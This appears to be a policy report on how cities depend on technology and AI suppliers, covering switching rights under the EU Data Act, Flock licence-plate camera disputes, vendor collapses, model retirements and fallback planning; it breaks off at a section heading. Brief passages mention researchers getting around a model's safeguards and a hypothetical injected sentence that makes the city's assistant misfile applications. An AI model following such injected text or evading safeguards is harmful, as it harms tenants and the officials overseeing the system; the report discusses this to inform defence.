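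When a customer changes AI supplier, the old provider has to hand over what the customer put in and what the service produced, but may keep material protected by its trade secrets or intellectual property rights. A city should therefore be able to take a tenant's application and the summary of it to a new supplier, but probably not a fine-tuned version of the old supplier's own model. Systems built mainly for one customer are exempt from several duties, including the ban on switching charges. A contractor could argue that this exemption covers a system like Eastmere's, which it assembled for a single city.

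Lawyers also disagree about how strong the right is. DLA Piper (2025) reads the Act as letting any covered customer end its contract whatever the terms, even if it was signed before September 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes this as unsettled. On a narrower reading, a customer with a fixed-term contract could demand only the transfer of its data. It is also unclear how many online software products the Act covers. A city should therefore write the right to leave into its contract instead of relying on the Act.

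The rules may soon change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft that Greenberg Traurig described in July 2026 would exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching duties, if the provider is small or had largely adapted a standard service to one customer. The ban on switching charges would still apply to these contracts. The draft would also state explicitly that proportionate penalties are allowed.

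The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). As of late November, negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The amendments are therefore not law, and the ban on charges is still due to start in January.

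### When lock-in is worth accepting

Cities also have good reasons to depend on one supplier. Large cloud companies have lower average costs than small ones, according to the CMA, and a customer that commits to one of them can get a discount. Products from a single company tend to work together, which helped make Copilot popular with British councils.

Scarce staff may be the strongest reason for a city to rely on one supplier. A town with two IT employees can learn one supplier's system well but would struggle to maintain two. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that small and medium-sized customers rarely use several cloud providers, and that even large ones tend to spend most of their money with one.

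Keeping the option to change supplier can cost more than it saves. Suppose Eastmere could pay $60,000 a year for a software layer that works with any supplier's model and reduces the switching cost from $600,000 to $250,000. The current supplier could then charge no more than about $456,000 a year before the city left. If it charges $500,000 today, the layer would save the city $44,000 a year, which is less than the layer costs. If it charges $535,000, the layer would save $79,000 a year and be worth buying, even if the city never switched, because the supplier would have to lower its price to keep the contract.

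Other precautions are much cheaper. Eastmere could keep its own copies of its prompts, test questions and training examples, and once a year it could export a sample of case files and check that another program can open them. Before signing the first contract, while several companies still want its business, it could also ask every bidder to state the renewal prices and the cost of leaving. British government guidance has similarly recommended that departments estimate exit costs at the start and count them against the existing supplier instead of the new one. Counting the costs this way makes no difference to a city that is already locked in, which has to pay the $600,000 either way, but it can change which supplier a city chooses in the first place.

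A city that wants to keep its supplier also needs these precautions, because if the supplier withdraws the product, the city has to pay the cost of switching whether or not the move saves money.

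## Who controls a system that the supplier runs

A city controls a system to the extent that it can carry out its own decisions about the system without the supplier's cooperation. A low switching cost does not give it this control. Suppose Eastmere could move to a new contractor at no cost. Until it did, the current contractor could still let a neighbouring county search the tenants' case files, and Eastmere might never find out. Conversely, a city that runs an old program on its own servers may be unable to afford a replacement, yet it decides who can log in and can turn the program off.

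### Five powers

Control consists mainly of five powers, which a city can hold separately.

| Power | What the city needs to know | Example in Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Who can read or copy the records, even after the contract ends | Whether the contractor may show case files to others |
| Settings | Who decides what the system does and shares | Who can let the agent send email without approval |
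| Updates | Who decides when features change | Whether a different model can start writing summaries overnight |
| Inspection | Whether the city can see what the system has done | Whether staff can read the agent's full logs |
| Shutdown | Whether the city can stop the system and confirm that it has stopped | Whether staff can cut the agent off from payments |

Each power requires both a legal right and the practical means to use it. Eastmere's contract might let the city stop the service at any time, but only the contractor has the password needed to stop it. Conversely, a city employee might be able to unplug a device that the contract forbids the city to touch.

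Cities have faced both problems with Flock Safety, which runs the largest network of automated licence plate readers in the United States. Its software lets police search the recorded plates by time and place. Cities pay a subscription, while Flock owns the cameras and is responsible for installing, maintaining and removing them, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*.

### Who could search the cameras' data

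Since 2023, Illinois has prohibited sharing license plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). In August 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras on Illinois roads. His office had audited a sample of 12 police agencies. He ordered Flock to shut off the access.

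Flock denied breaking the law in Illinois or any other state and said nobody had shown it a basis for the allegation, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Flock contract termination talks persist after cameras reinstalled, city orders cease-and-desist* (2025). But it paused its federal pilot programmes and acknowledged it had not set up separate permissions for federal users in places that restrict immigration searches. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether Flock broke the law. Either way, a police department in Illinois could not have relied on its own rules to keep federal agents out.

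Mountain View, California, found a similar problem in early 2026. A "nationwide" setting had let federal agencies search the city's data, and a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of its 30 cameras since they were installed. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), from the police oversight board in Berkeley, California, describes the case. More than 250 California agencies had run about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. One search can cover many cities' cameras at once, so this figure does not show how often a search found a Mountain View driver.

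The board wrote that Flock had turned on both features without telling the city, and that nobody had been reviewing the access logs. Mountain View therefore did not control the settings and had not used its power to inspect. According to the City of Mountain View, Flock assured the city that it had improved its systems and no longer enabled sharing outside California. The police chief nevertheless announced on 2 February, in *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (2026), that he was turning off all the cameras. The council ended the contract three weeks later.

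Flock says its customers own their data, decide who can see it and can check every search in an audit log. It also says federal sharing is off by default. Flock Safety's *Grass Valley CA PD*, a web page the company hosts for the police in Grass Valley, California, describes the department as the owner of the data.

Owning its data gives a city some protection. The contract that Flock proposed to Berkeley barred the company from selling or sharing the city's data unless the contract allowed it or the city authorised it in writing. But a city may still be unable to access data it owns or keep others from accessing it. When the Los Angeles police let their agreement with Flock lapse in the summer of 2026, they lost access to the data in Flock's cloud, according to *LAPD was one of Flock Safety’s biggest government customers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The department wanted a new contract that would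 give it ownership of all data and metadata and forbid Flock to pass them on or train AI on them.

Exceptions in a contract can also weaken a city's control over its data. Berkeley's draft let Flock keep "anonymized" data permanently and use it to develop products, even after the contract ended. The Police Accountability Board objected that records of where and when a car travelled are easy to trace back to a person. For example, a record of a car leaving the same house every morning can identify the driver even without a plate number. According to Michigan Public (2026), Hillsborough, North Carolina, left Flock because its leaders feared a clause would let the company disclose data to any government or third party on a "good faith belief" that this was necessary.

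Flock has since shortened the time it keeps data and let customers limit the kinds of offence outside agencies can search for. It will also require police to turn on a tool that flags abnormal searches, according to CBS News' *Crystal police take down Flock cameras after residents express privacy concerns*. These changes should protect drivers better. They also show Flock's control over the settings, which it can change for thousands of police departments at once.

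### Two cases of sharing by the police themselves

Sometimes the city, rather than the supplier, is responsible for unwanted sharing. Dayton, Ohio, approved its plate readers in 2022 under rules that required authorisation before anyone shared the data outside the police department. Biometric Update reported that a police commander nevertheless enabled automated sharing without setting up the required reviews. Outside agencies then ran about 7,100 searches with immigration-related justifications through a system that could include Dayton's cameras. The US Border Patrol ran 3,703 of those searches.

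Investigators found no evidence that Dayton's officers intentionally helped immigration enforcement, and the police chief called the lapse a departmental failure. A new head of the division noticed the sharing in October 2025, but the city did not turn all of it off until April 2026. The city could not determine how many of the searches found a vehicle in Dayton.

The police department in Forest Park, Illinois, gave Customs and Border Protection access to its license plate data through a Motorola Solutions system, according to the television station WAND. Motorola helped shut off the access when the state ordered it. Dayton and Forest Park both controlled their settings, and in both places the harm came from how the police used that control. A city that takes more control from its supplier therefore also needs someone outside the police department to check the settings and logs.

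### Cameras that returned after cities had removed them

Evanston, Illinois, deactivated all 19 of its cameras on 26 August 2025 in response to the state audit. It gave Flock notice that the contract would end on 26 September, according to the City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). The contract had been due to run until 2029. Cameras disappeared from their poles during the notice period, but residents then saw that some were back. The city said that Flock had reinstalled them without permission, and on 18 September it ordered the company to stop.

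Flock said the reinstalled cameras were inactive and promised to take them down. City officials covered them with plastic bags to make sure they could not record. The last two came down in March 2026, only after a local news organisation asked Flock why they were still there.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed 16 Flock Safety cameras in late October 2025. A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge. They were following an old work order that should have been cancelled along with the account, according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025). The statement does not make clear who should have cancelled it. The city called the installation a material breach and ended the contract. A Flock lobbyist told the council that the company had taken the cameras down and that nobody had accessed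 any data.

Eugene, Oregon, had a more serious failure because a camera kept collecting data. Officials told Flock in October 2025 to turn off the city's 57 cameras, but at least one was still active weeks later, according to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*. An online portal showed nearly 8,500 vehicles captured in the preceding 30 days. Ky Fireside, a resident who campaigns against the cameras, noticed this and alerted the city. Fireside said Flock's system gave Eugene no way to turn the cameras off itself. Eugene ended its contract, although its police chief still supported plate readers in general.

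Similar disputes followed in four smaller cities in 2026.

| City | What the city decided | What happened next | Flock's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verona, Wisconsin | Not to renew its contract for three cameras | Flock told staff not to remove them, so the city covered them with bags | The city had declined to renew instead of cancelling |
| Grass Valley, California | To end its contract in August and take the cameras down | Repair crews put at least two back | The removals triggered automatic maintenance orders |
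| Dayton, Minnesota | To suspend its programme in August | Two cameras were back in service in September | None reported |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | To cancel its contract in September | Flock's head office did not reply for more than a week, so police unplugged the cameras | None; it did not answer the reporter's questions |

Verona's emails with Flock give the most detailed view of such a dispute. 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* reports that the city asked Flock several times to remove its cameras. A Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely, and one work order scheduled maintenance instead of removal. The mayor said he was certain the cameras still worked after the contract ended. *Verona has waited months for Flock cameras to come down* (Holmes, 2026) reports that crews were due to begin removing them in February 2026.

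Plymouth could cut off its own access to Flock's camera data, but it could not tell whether the cameras were still recording. The day after the council's vote on 22 September, police suspended all the city's Flock accounts, so officers could no longer search the data, and notified the company. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that after more than a week without a reply from Flock's head office, the police chief had staff unplug the cameras. By 23 October the chief still had no date for removing the cameras, which he acknowledged were Flock's property.

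Feder has a personal stake in the story because police stopped him in June after the cameras wrongly flagged his car, but he quotes the chief directly and checked two of the unplugged cameras himself. In early November his publication, The Drive, found a contractor replacing one of them. The man said Flock had hired him and given him a work order, according to AutoSpies' *Why?*, which reposted part of the story.

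### Whether automatic maintenance explains the returns

Flock gave its fullest explanation for Grass Valley, where it said police had taken the cameras down before the cancellation process was complete, according to TechRadar's *Flock’s controversial cameras were removed from this Californian city over privacy concerns*. Flock said its automated maintenance system then created work orders and sent crews to put the cameras back. The police also suspected that old maintenance work was the cause. They said they had sent termination notices by email and certified mail and received no response, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*.

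The explanation is plausible because a system that monitors thousands of cameras probably cannot distinguish a camera that a city has unplugged from one that has broken. Work orders also played a part in Cambridge, Verona, Plymouth and Dayton, Minnesota. Poor coordination would explain most of what happened, and no public evidence shows that Flock's managers decided to defy a city.

However, the explanation becomes less satisfactory as the cases accumulate. Flock knew by December 2025 that an outstanding work order could put cameras back in a city that had rejected them, yet this was still happening eleven months later. Dayton, Minnesota, learned of a maintenance order on 17 September 2026 and told Flock the next day not to do any work, according to CBS News' *Dayton city leaders say Flock installed two cameras without permission*, but a camera returned to service anyway. In its reply about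 Grass Valley, Flock also assumes that a cancellation takes effect only when the company finishes processing it, which would let the supplier decide when a customer has left.

The cities made mistakes too. Police in Dayton, Minnesota, took the cameras down on 20 August because vandals had been damaging them, and the council suspended the programme on 25 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock ignores Minnesota city’s orders not to reinstall AI surveillance cameras*. The published accounts do not mention any notice to Flock before 18 September. If nobody had told the company, its system had no information showing that the missing cameras were anything other than faults.

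Cities often did not know what their contracts allowed. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that officials in Evanston and Dayton, Ohio, told residents they were unsure whether they could immediately deactivate or remove the cameras. Dayton police were also reportedly unsure whether the cameras were still active. Rogelberg reports instead that the cameras were already off and that the bags were meant to reassure residents. Residents could not tell which account was right by looking at a camera, but they could see that a bagged camera could not photograph cars.

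### How many cities have left

Flock has also removed cameras without a public dispute. It took down all 24 in Redmond, Washington, after the council ended the contract in July 2026, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *All Flock cameras removed in Redmond, WA*. In Delavan, Wisconsin, crews removed the cameras the day after the council's vote, according to TMJ4's *Delavan residents celebrate after city votes to immediately remove Flock cameras*. El Cerrito, California, had to wait longer, as its contract expired on 6 June and Flock said removing the 40 cameras would take until 18 August, 73 days later, according to KALW's *El Cerrito begins removing Flock cameras* (2026).

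Large cities, including Denver, have also cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts, according to The Collegian's *Fort Collins cancels Flock Safety contract as cameras are removed statewide* (2026). In Syracuse, New York, the council approved a contract for plate readers from Flock's rival Axon in February 2026, and in March it revoked Flock's permission to use city streets. The city told Flock on 27 March and again on 14 April to remove its equipment, then unplugged the readers when Flock had not done so, according to the local news site Central Current. Flock eventually removed all 13 readers.

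Syracuse was at most weakly locked in, because it could choose a new supplier and sign a contract. But for months it could not get the old supplier's devices off its streets. Changing suppliers also may not give a city more control. The American Civil Liberties Union has warned that replacing Flock with another company will not necessarily solve the privacy problems.

In the latest count, DeFlock, an advocacy group that maps plate readers and opposes their use, listed 153 cities that had rejected them, according to Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*, written after 29 September 2026. Newsweek used DeFlock's data to count 149 cities and counties between January and August, more than half of them in August. The totals are closer than expected, since several more places rejected them in September. DeFlock's list may be out of date, or the two counts may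 use different classifications.

Both totals include more than cancelled contracts. Newsweek also counted places that rejected a proposed contract or only deactivated their cameras, and DeFlock's tracker included Los Angeles, which began renegotiating with Flock within days of letting its agreement lapse. Richmond, California, turned its cameras back on after shutting them down for several months. Flock says it works with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, so the 153 cities would make up about 3 per cent of them if each had one such agency. Customers can leave Flock, but most have stayed.

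### AI features that cities could not decline

A city cannot physically block an AI feature in its office software the way it can cover a camera. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on cities' control of such products. The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. The employees helped to buy or oversee AI, and most worked in technology departments. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme and compared them with whichever of the cities' policies, purchasing handbooks and contract templates they could get.

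Suppliers often withheld information that the cities needed to judge a product, commonly by claiming it as their intellectual property. Three employees said they were refused accuracy figures for separate groups, such as demographic groups. Two could not find out whether the supplier would train its models on the city's data. One city wanted to monitor a gunshot detection system, but the supplier provided neither evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so staff had to invent their own measures.

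Problems continued after the cities had signed contracts. Three employees reported that suppliers had refused to give their city access to data collected on its own staff or residents. Three said suppliers would not let the city keep its data out of AI training, and two said the same about new AI features. Six had struggled to disable AI features, such as productivity tools added to office products, in software their city needed. A supplier can add AI this way under an old contract, so a city may end up with AI it never chose to buy.

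Some cities did refuse. One stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the service's AI notetaker. In another, an IT director turned down a product after the supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. She had the authority to refuse because her city required an AI review before any purchase. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

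These numbers do not show how common the problems are. Several employees may have described the same product, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts, which favoured large cities. Ten of the 19 participants worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents. Johnson and colleagues also did not interview suppliers, who might have had good reasons for some refusals. For example, a company that lets a customer inspect its model's internal numbers risks having them copied. That risk is a much weaker reason to refuse when a city asks for data about its own residents.

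The bias towards large cities may make the findings too optimistic, because a small town has less to offer a supplier and fewer specialists to negotiate. Cities also acquired many of the products without negotiating, and usually accepted the terms that came with them. Employees used free tools, bought cheap ones with a purchasing card, or joined a contract that another government had already signed.

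### Contract terms that would have changed these outcomes

Berkeley's Police Accountability Board examined the proposed Flock contract clause by clause in March 2026 and asked the council to demand nine changes. The board is an oversight body and not neutral, and it received the document less than 27 hours before its meeting. But it cites specific clauses, several of which correspond closely to the problems in other cities.

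Under the draft contract, Berkeley could terminate only if Flock became insolvent or committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. The contract did not define a material breach. Flock could terminate if a scandal in Berkeley threatened the company's reputation. The board asked for a right to leave on reasonable notice without proving a breach. Elgin Community College in Illinois says that Flock refused to cancel its contract, and the cameras stayed until the contract ran out in April 2026, according to CBS News' *Flock cameras removed from Elgin Community College campus*.

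A contract could give the supplier 30 days to collect its equipment, after which the city could take it down and store it without liability. With such a clause, Verona and Plymouth would not have had to wait for Flock's permission. The police chief in Crystal, Minnesota, took the cameras and poles down himself and kept them in a garage for Flock to collect. A clear clause would spare other chiefs the legal uncertainty of doing the same.

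A daily charge would give the supplier a reason to remove its cameras quickly. If Evanston's contract had charged Flock $100 a day for each camera still in place 30 days after termination, the last two cameras would have cost Flock at least $25,200 by March. Delavan paid $27,000 a year for nine cameras. At that price, Evanston's 19 would have cost $57,000 a year, so the charge would have been nearly half of a year's fees.

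**A shutdown that the city can trigger.** The city should be able to stop the cameras recording without asking the supplier, and see confirmation that they have stopped. A right that exists only in the contract would not be enough. Eugene had told Flock to turn off its cameras, and at least one was still active. The same command should cancel all outstanding work orders, including those already sent to contractors. A shutdown of this kind would have addressed the failure in Eugene and probably prevented the reinstallations in Cambridge and Grass Valley.

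Eastmere could keep the ability to shut down the agent in its housing system by owning the accounts the agent uses for email, case records and payments. If city staff could not reach the contractor, they could disable those accounts to stop the agent from acting. They would have to rehearse this, because cutting off the agent halfway through a payment run could leave some tenants without their rent money.

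**Proof of deletion.** Berkeley's board wanted Flock to delete all the city's data at the end of the contract, including the anonymised copies, and to certify this in writing. A certificate can be wrong, so a city should also have the right to send an auditor. Deletion also does not remove copies that outside agencies have already made. Before asking for deletion, the city has to export any records it needs for open investigations or must keep by law. Otherwise it could lose its own evidence, much as the Los Angeles police lost access to theirs.

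The draft let Flock make any upgrade it considered necessary to stay competitive. The board believed that similar clauses had allowed the company to turn on nationwide and statewide searches in Mountain View and elsewhere. It proposed requiring the city's written consent before Flock activates or changes any feature that affects who can see or search the data. Most security repairs would not need consent under this proposal. Requiring approval for every repair would leave weaknesses open for longer.

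This clause would not have helped Dayton, Ohio, where the city's own commander turned the sharing on. A city could require two named officials from different departments to approve any change in sharing. Berkeley's board also recommended checking the access logs at least monthly, which could have exposed Mountain View's problem within weeks instead of after more than a year.

How well all these terms protect a city depends on what happens when the supplier breaks them. Berkeley's draft limited Flock's total liability to the fees of the preceding 12 months, about $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme, however many residents a failure affected. The board asked for minimum penalties outside that limit, high enough that complying would be cheaper than paying them.

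A supplier may refuse the terms a city wants, and the city has the most bargaining power before it signs. The sheriff of Lorain County, Ohio, said he ended his county's agreement with Flock because the company had proposed new terms that favoured it in disputes, including moving disputes from the county to Atlanta. A small town that joins another government's contract usually cannot negotiate, but it can read several such contracts and join one that already includes the terms it wants.

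## When the supplier withdraws, changes or closes the product

Some cities could not get rid of cameras they had rejected, while other public bodies have suddenly lost services they wanted to keep. A service can end suddenly because the supplier goes out of business, a developer retires the model, criminals attack the supplier, or a government orders the supplier to stop.

### A chatbot maker that collapsed

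The Los Angeles Unified School District, which is separate from the city government, bought a chatbot from AllHere, a start-up that soon failed. The school board approved the competitively bid $6.2 million contract in June 2023, according to LA School Report. AllHere promised that the chatbot, Ed, would give students and families tailored guidance. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho presented Ed in March 2024, but it never fully launched, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho’s big bet on AI imploded at L.A. schools* (2026). AllHere furloughed nearly all its employees, and the district dropped the company about three months after the presentation. By then the district had paid about half of a possible $6 million over five years, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

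Families lost less than one might expect from the chatbot's price. The information that Ed gave out stayed available on the district's own platform, according to Privacy International's *$3 million chatbot lasts three months in LA schools*.

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They accuse her of defrauding investors of nearly $10 million by inflating the company's revenue and customer numbers. By February 2026 the court had repeatedly postponed hearings in her case.

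That month the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in an investigation that sources linked to the AllHere contract. He resigned in June. The school board had warned him that it might dismiss him over benefits he allegedly failed to disclose, including a trip that AllHere allegedly paid for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho was threatened with possible dismissal before he resigned as LAUSD superintendent* (2026). His representative said none of the allegations would have justified dismissal. Carvalho denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when Education Week (2026) reviewed the case in June.

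It is unclear whether checking AllHere's accounts would have protected the district. Prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin set up a false email address in the name of a real financial consultant and used it to send investors invented figures, according to EdWeek Market Brief (2024). A school district that asked for AllHere's figures might have received the same ones. But she also allegedly listed as customers school districts that had never had a contract with AllHere, and a few phone calls to those districts could have exposed that. A buyer can also limit its loss by paying only for parts of the product that already work.

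### A model that the developer retires

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before and brought it back after some paying customers said they needed more time to adjust.

The January notice affected people who use ChatGPT's own chat window, as many city employees do, but it did not change the programming interface (API) that contractors' software uses. API customers get more time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. For example, on 2 June 2026 OpenAI announced that an image model would shut down on 1 December.

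OpenAI emails these notices to the customers who use the model, which in Eastmere means the contractor. If the contractor waits four months to tell the city, the city has two months left. The city's contract should therefore require the contractor to forward such notices within a few days.

The replacement model can behave differently even with the same prompts, because a model's response to a prompt depends on its training, and the new model was trained on different examples. Eastmere's prompt might tell the model to mark a case urgent if the tenant "may soon lose her home". One model might apply this to any tenant with an eviction notice, and another only to tenants with a court date. The contractor will also have adjusted the wording to suit the old model. If that model tended to leave out exceptions, the prompt may stress them, and a new model that already includes exceptions may then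 list so many that the answer is hard to find.

When a supplier replaces a model, average accuracy can improve even though the new model gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. Suppose Eastmere keeps 200 old applications with answers that its officers have checked. The old model gets 186 right and the new one 188. The new model corrects 12 of the old mistakes but makes 10 new ones. If all 10 concern tenants who sublet a room, the city has a problem that the average does not reveal. Staff should read every case in which the two models disagree.

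If the developer retires the embedding model used for search, the contractor has to recompute the vectors for the whole knowledge base before the chatbot can use the new one, because vectors from different embedding models are not comparable.

### An attack that silenced emergency alerts

The failure of CodeRED, an emergency alert service that did not use AI, shows what happens when local governments suddenly lose a service that runs on a supplier's computers. Police, fire departments and emergency managers used CodeRED to send warnings to people in a chosen area by phone call, text and email (Paganini, 2025, *Emergency alerts go dark after cyberattack on OnSolve CodeRED*). According to SecurityWeek, the criminal group INC Ransom said it broke into the supplier's systems on 1 November 2025 and encrypted files there on 10 November.

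Customers lost access that day and did not get the old system back. Three days later, Fort Worth, Texas, told residents in its *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) that the supplier had given it only limited information about the breach. The federal government also disconnected agencies that used CodeRED to send warnings through its national alert system. An agency that had counted on the national system as its backup could therefore lose both systems at once.

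*CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025), from Beltrami County, Minnesota, directed residents to the sheriff's and emergency managers' Facebook pages and the county website, among other channels. Those pages would help during a slow flood but would not wake residents for a tornado.

The supplier moved customers to a new version of CodeRED but had to restore their data from a backup dated 31 March, so some accounts were missing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*. The backup was more than seven months old. If Eastmere received 10,000 applications a year and its contractor had only a backup that old, the city would lose about 6,100 applications. Local governments in 15 states issued notices about the attack, and some agencies tried to cancel their contracts.

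### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Three days later, a US export control order barred all foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lawfare describes this as the first time the US government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

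The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days.

The model came back with a stricter filter, which blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer whose software worked on 11 June could therefore get different results in July from a model with the same name.

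No public report appears to describe a city service that stopped because of the order. The complaints in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) came from the cybersecurity and technology industries. Few cities could have built anything on models that were three days old, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A product that automatically switches to the newest model could still have been affected, a risk that National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes for businesses. A city can avoid this risk by asking its contractor to specify a fixed version of the model.

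Cities may have more to lose from future interruptions. On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced an agreement that offers Claude to the state's cities and counties at half price. Maryland already had a Claude-based assistant for people seeking food stamps. After the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, a columnist for The Banner asked what would happen to the assistant, but did not report an interruption.

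A city also can't tell which models a future order might cover. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, reports that the government has a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but that as of October it had not published the framework and it was unclear which models were included. Judging by what happened in June, the newest and most capable models are the most exposed. A housing office rarely needs those, but an older model will usually be closer to retirement.

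### Two suppliers that share a model

Buying from two suppliers doesn't protect a customer if both depend on the same thing. Fable 5, for example, was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, but in June a customer with accounts at all four would still have lost access to the model.

A second supplier helps less the more it has in common with the first. Suppose each supplier is down 1 per cent of the time for reasons of its own, and each model is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time. If all these failures are independent, the city would lose service for the following amount of time in an average year.

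| Arrangement | Time without service |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 5.5 days |
| Two suppliers, same model | 1.9 days |
| Two suppliers, different models | 2 hours |

A second supplier that uses the same model still removes about two-thirds of the lost time, and it would protect the city if one of the two companies collapsed as AllHere did. But nearly all of the remaining 1.9 lost days come from the shared model. A shared cloud or login service would have a similar effect. The city should ask both bidders which model, cloud and login service they use, and require them to report any change.

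Even two different models may not be fully independent. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The limit delayed new models but did not remove existing ones.

In response to the June order, the consultancy Gartner advised organisations not to tie their most important AI work to any one model or provider. In this case, a second model from the same provider would have been enough. Opus 4.8 was available throughout, and a city that had already tested its prompts on it could have switched the same evening. Without those tests, a city would have had to use the model untested or go without one.

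### A model the city hosts itself

Some developers publish their models' internal numbers, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy. If Eastmere runs a copy on its own server, no supplier can retire it or turn it off, and the model's behaviour stays the same until the city changes it. A government could still ban its use.

The city would have to secure and repair the server, which criminals could attack as they attacked CodeRED's supplier. The city would also need its own filters against hidden instructions, because the copy would lack the safeguards a supplier adds around its model. The copy would replace only the model, so if the contractor failed, Eastmere would still lose the upload portal, the agent and the links to other systems.

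For a small office, working by hand may be the cheaper fallback. Suppose an application takes an officer 25 minutes with the assistant and an hour without it. Eastmere receives about 385 applications in two weeks, so an interruption of that length would add 225 hours of work, or $11,250 at $50 an hour. A standby server costing $30,000 a year would have to prevent nearly three such interruptions every year to pay for itself in staff time alone. Self-hosting makes more sense for a city that would use the model every day, or for work that people cannot do by hand in time.

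### Two weeks without the contractor

Suppose Eastmere's contractor goes bankrupt and its whole system stops. The city's email, phones and finance system still work because other companies supply them. The housing-aid office would need the following to keep going.

| Task | What has stopped | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answering tenants' questions | The chatbot | A web page with the current rules and a staffed phone line |
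| Accepting applications | The upload portal | Paper forms and an email address for documents |
| Opening existing cases | The case records | Last night's export, on city storage and in a common format |
| Finding urgent cases | The urgency labels | A simple written rule, such as a court date within 14 days |
| Checking county benefits | The agent's link to the county | Officers' own logins, or a named person at the county |
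| Paying landlords | The agent's payment drafts | One officer who can enter payments and another who can approve them |

On the first day, somebody has to compare the export with the finance system to find payments that officers approved but the agent never submitted. Otherwise some landlords would go unpaid, or officers would pay them twice.

The office also has too few people to process all the applications by hand. If four officers can each spend six hours a day on applications, they have 240 hours in ten working days. The work takes about 160 hours with the assistant, but by hand they can finish only 240 of the 385 applications. If a quarter of the applications are urgent, the officers can decide all 96 of those and 144 others, and 145 people have to wait. Three trained employees from other departments could clear the rest. Without them, the officers would need about eight working days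 to catch up once they had a working assistant again.

The same officers could not keep up if they also had to write the 300 email replies that the assistant sends each day. An automatic message could give the phone number and the current deadlines, and the city could extend any deadline it set itself. It may have no power to extend deadlines set by state law, so the plan should list those separately.

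These measures won't work if the office first tries them on the day of a failure. After the CodeRED attack, CPO Magazine reported advice to hold drills for the failure of an alert system. Eastmere could hold a similar drill by working without its assistant for one day a year. With about 38 applications that day, this would take about 22 extra hours of work. The office would find out whether the export opens, whether officers' logins have expired and whether anyone still knows how to enter a payment.

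A new contractor can also start from the copies of prompts and checked test cases that Eastmere keeps in case it changes supplier. Before the office reconnects any assistant, even the old one, it should run the 200 test applications again. It also has to enter the decisions officers made on paper, or the agent may ask tenants for documents they have already handed in and draft payments their landlords have already received.

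## Whether dependence on one supplier makes attacks worse

Dependence on one contractor could make an attack on a city's AI system more harmful. Suppose a landlord finds a sentence that makes Eastmere's assistant send applications to the archive. Only the contractor can read the full logs, so the city may be unable to detect the attack or trace its source. Only the contractor can change the filter, and a city that cannot leave its contractor has little power to demand repairs and cannot move to a more resistant model. If other cities use the same software, the flaw exposes them too.

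No published study appears to compare attacks on cities that depend on one supplier with attacks on cities that do not, so the argument that such dependence makes attacks worse has to be judged by how well each of its premises holds.

### Detecting an attack without seeing inside the system

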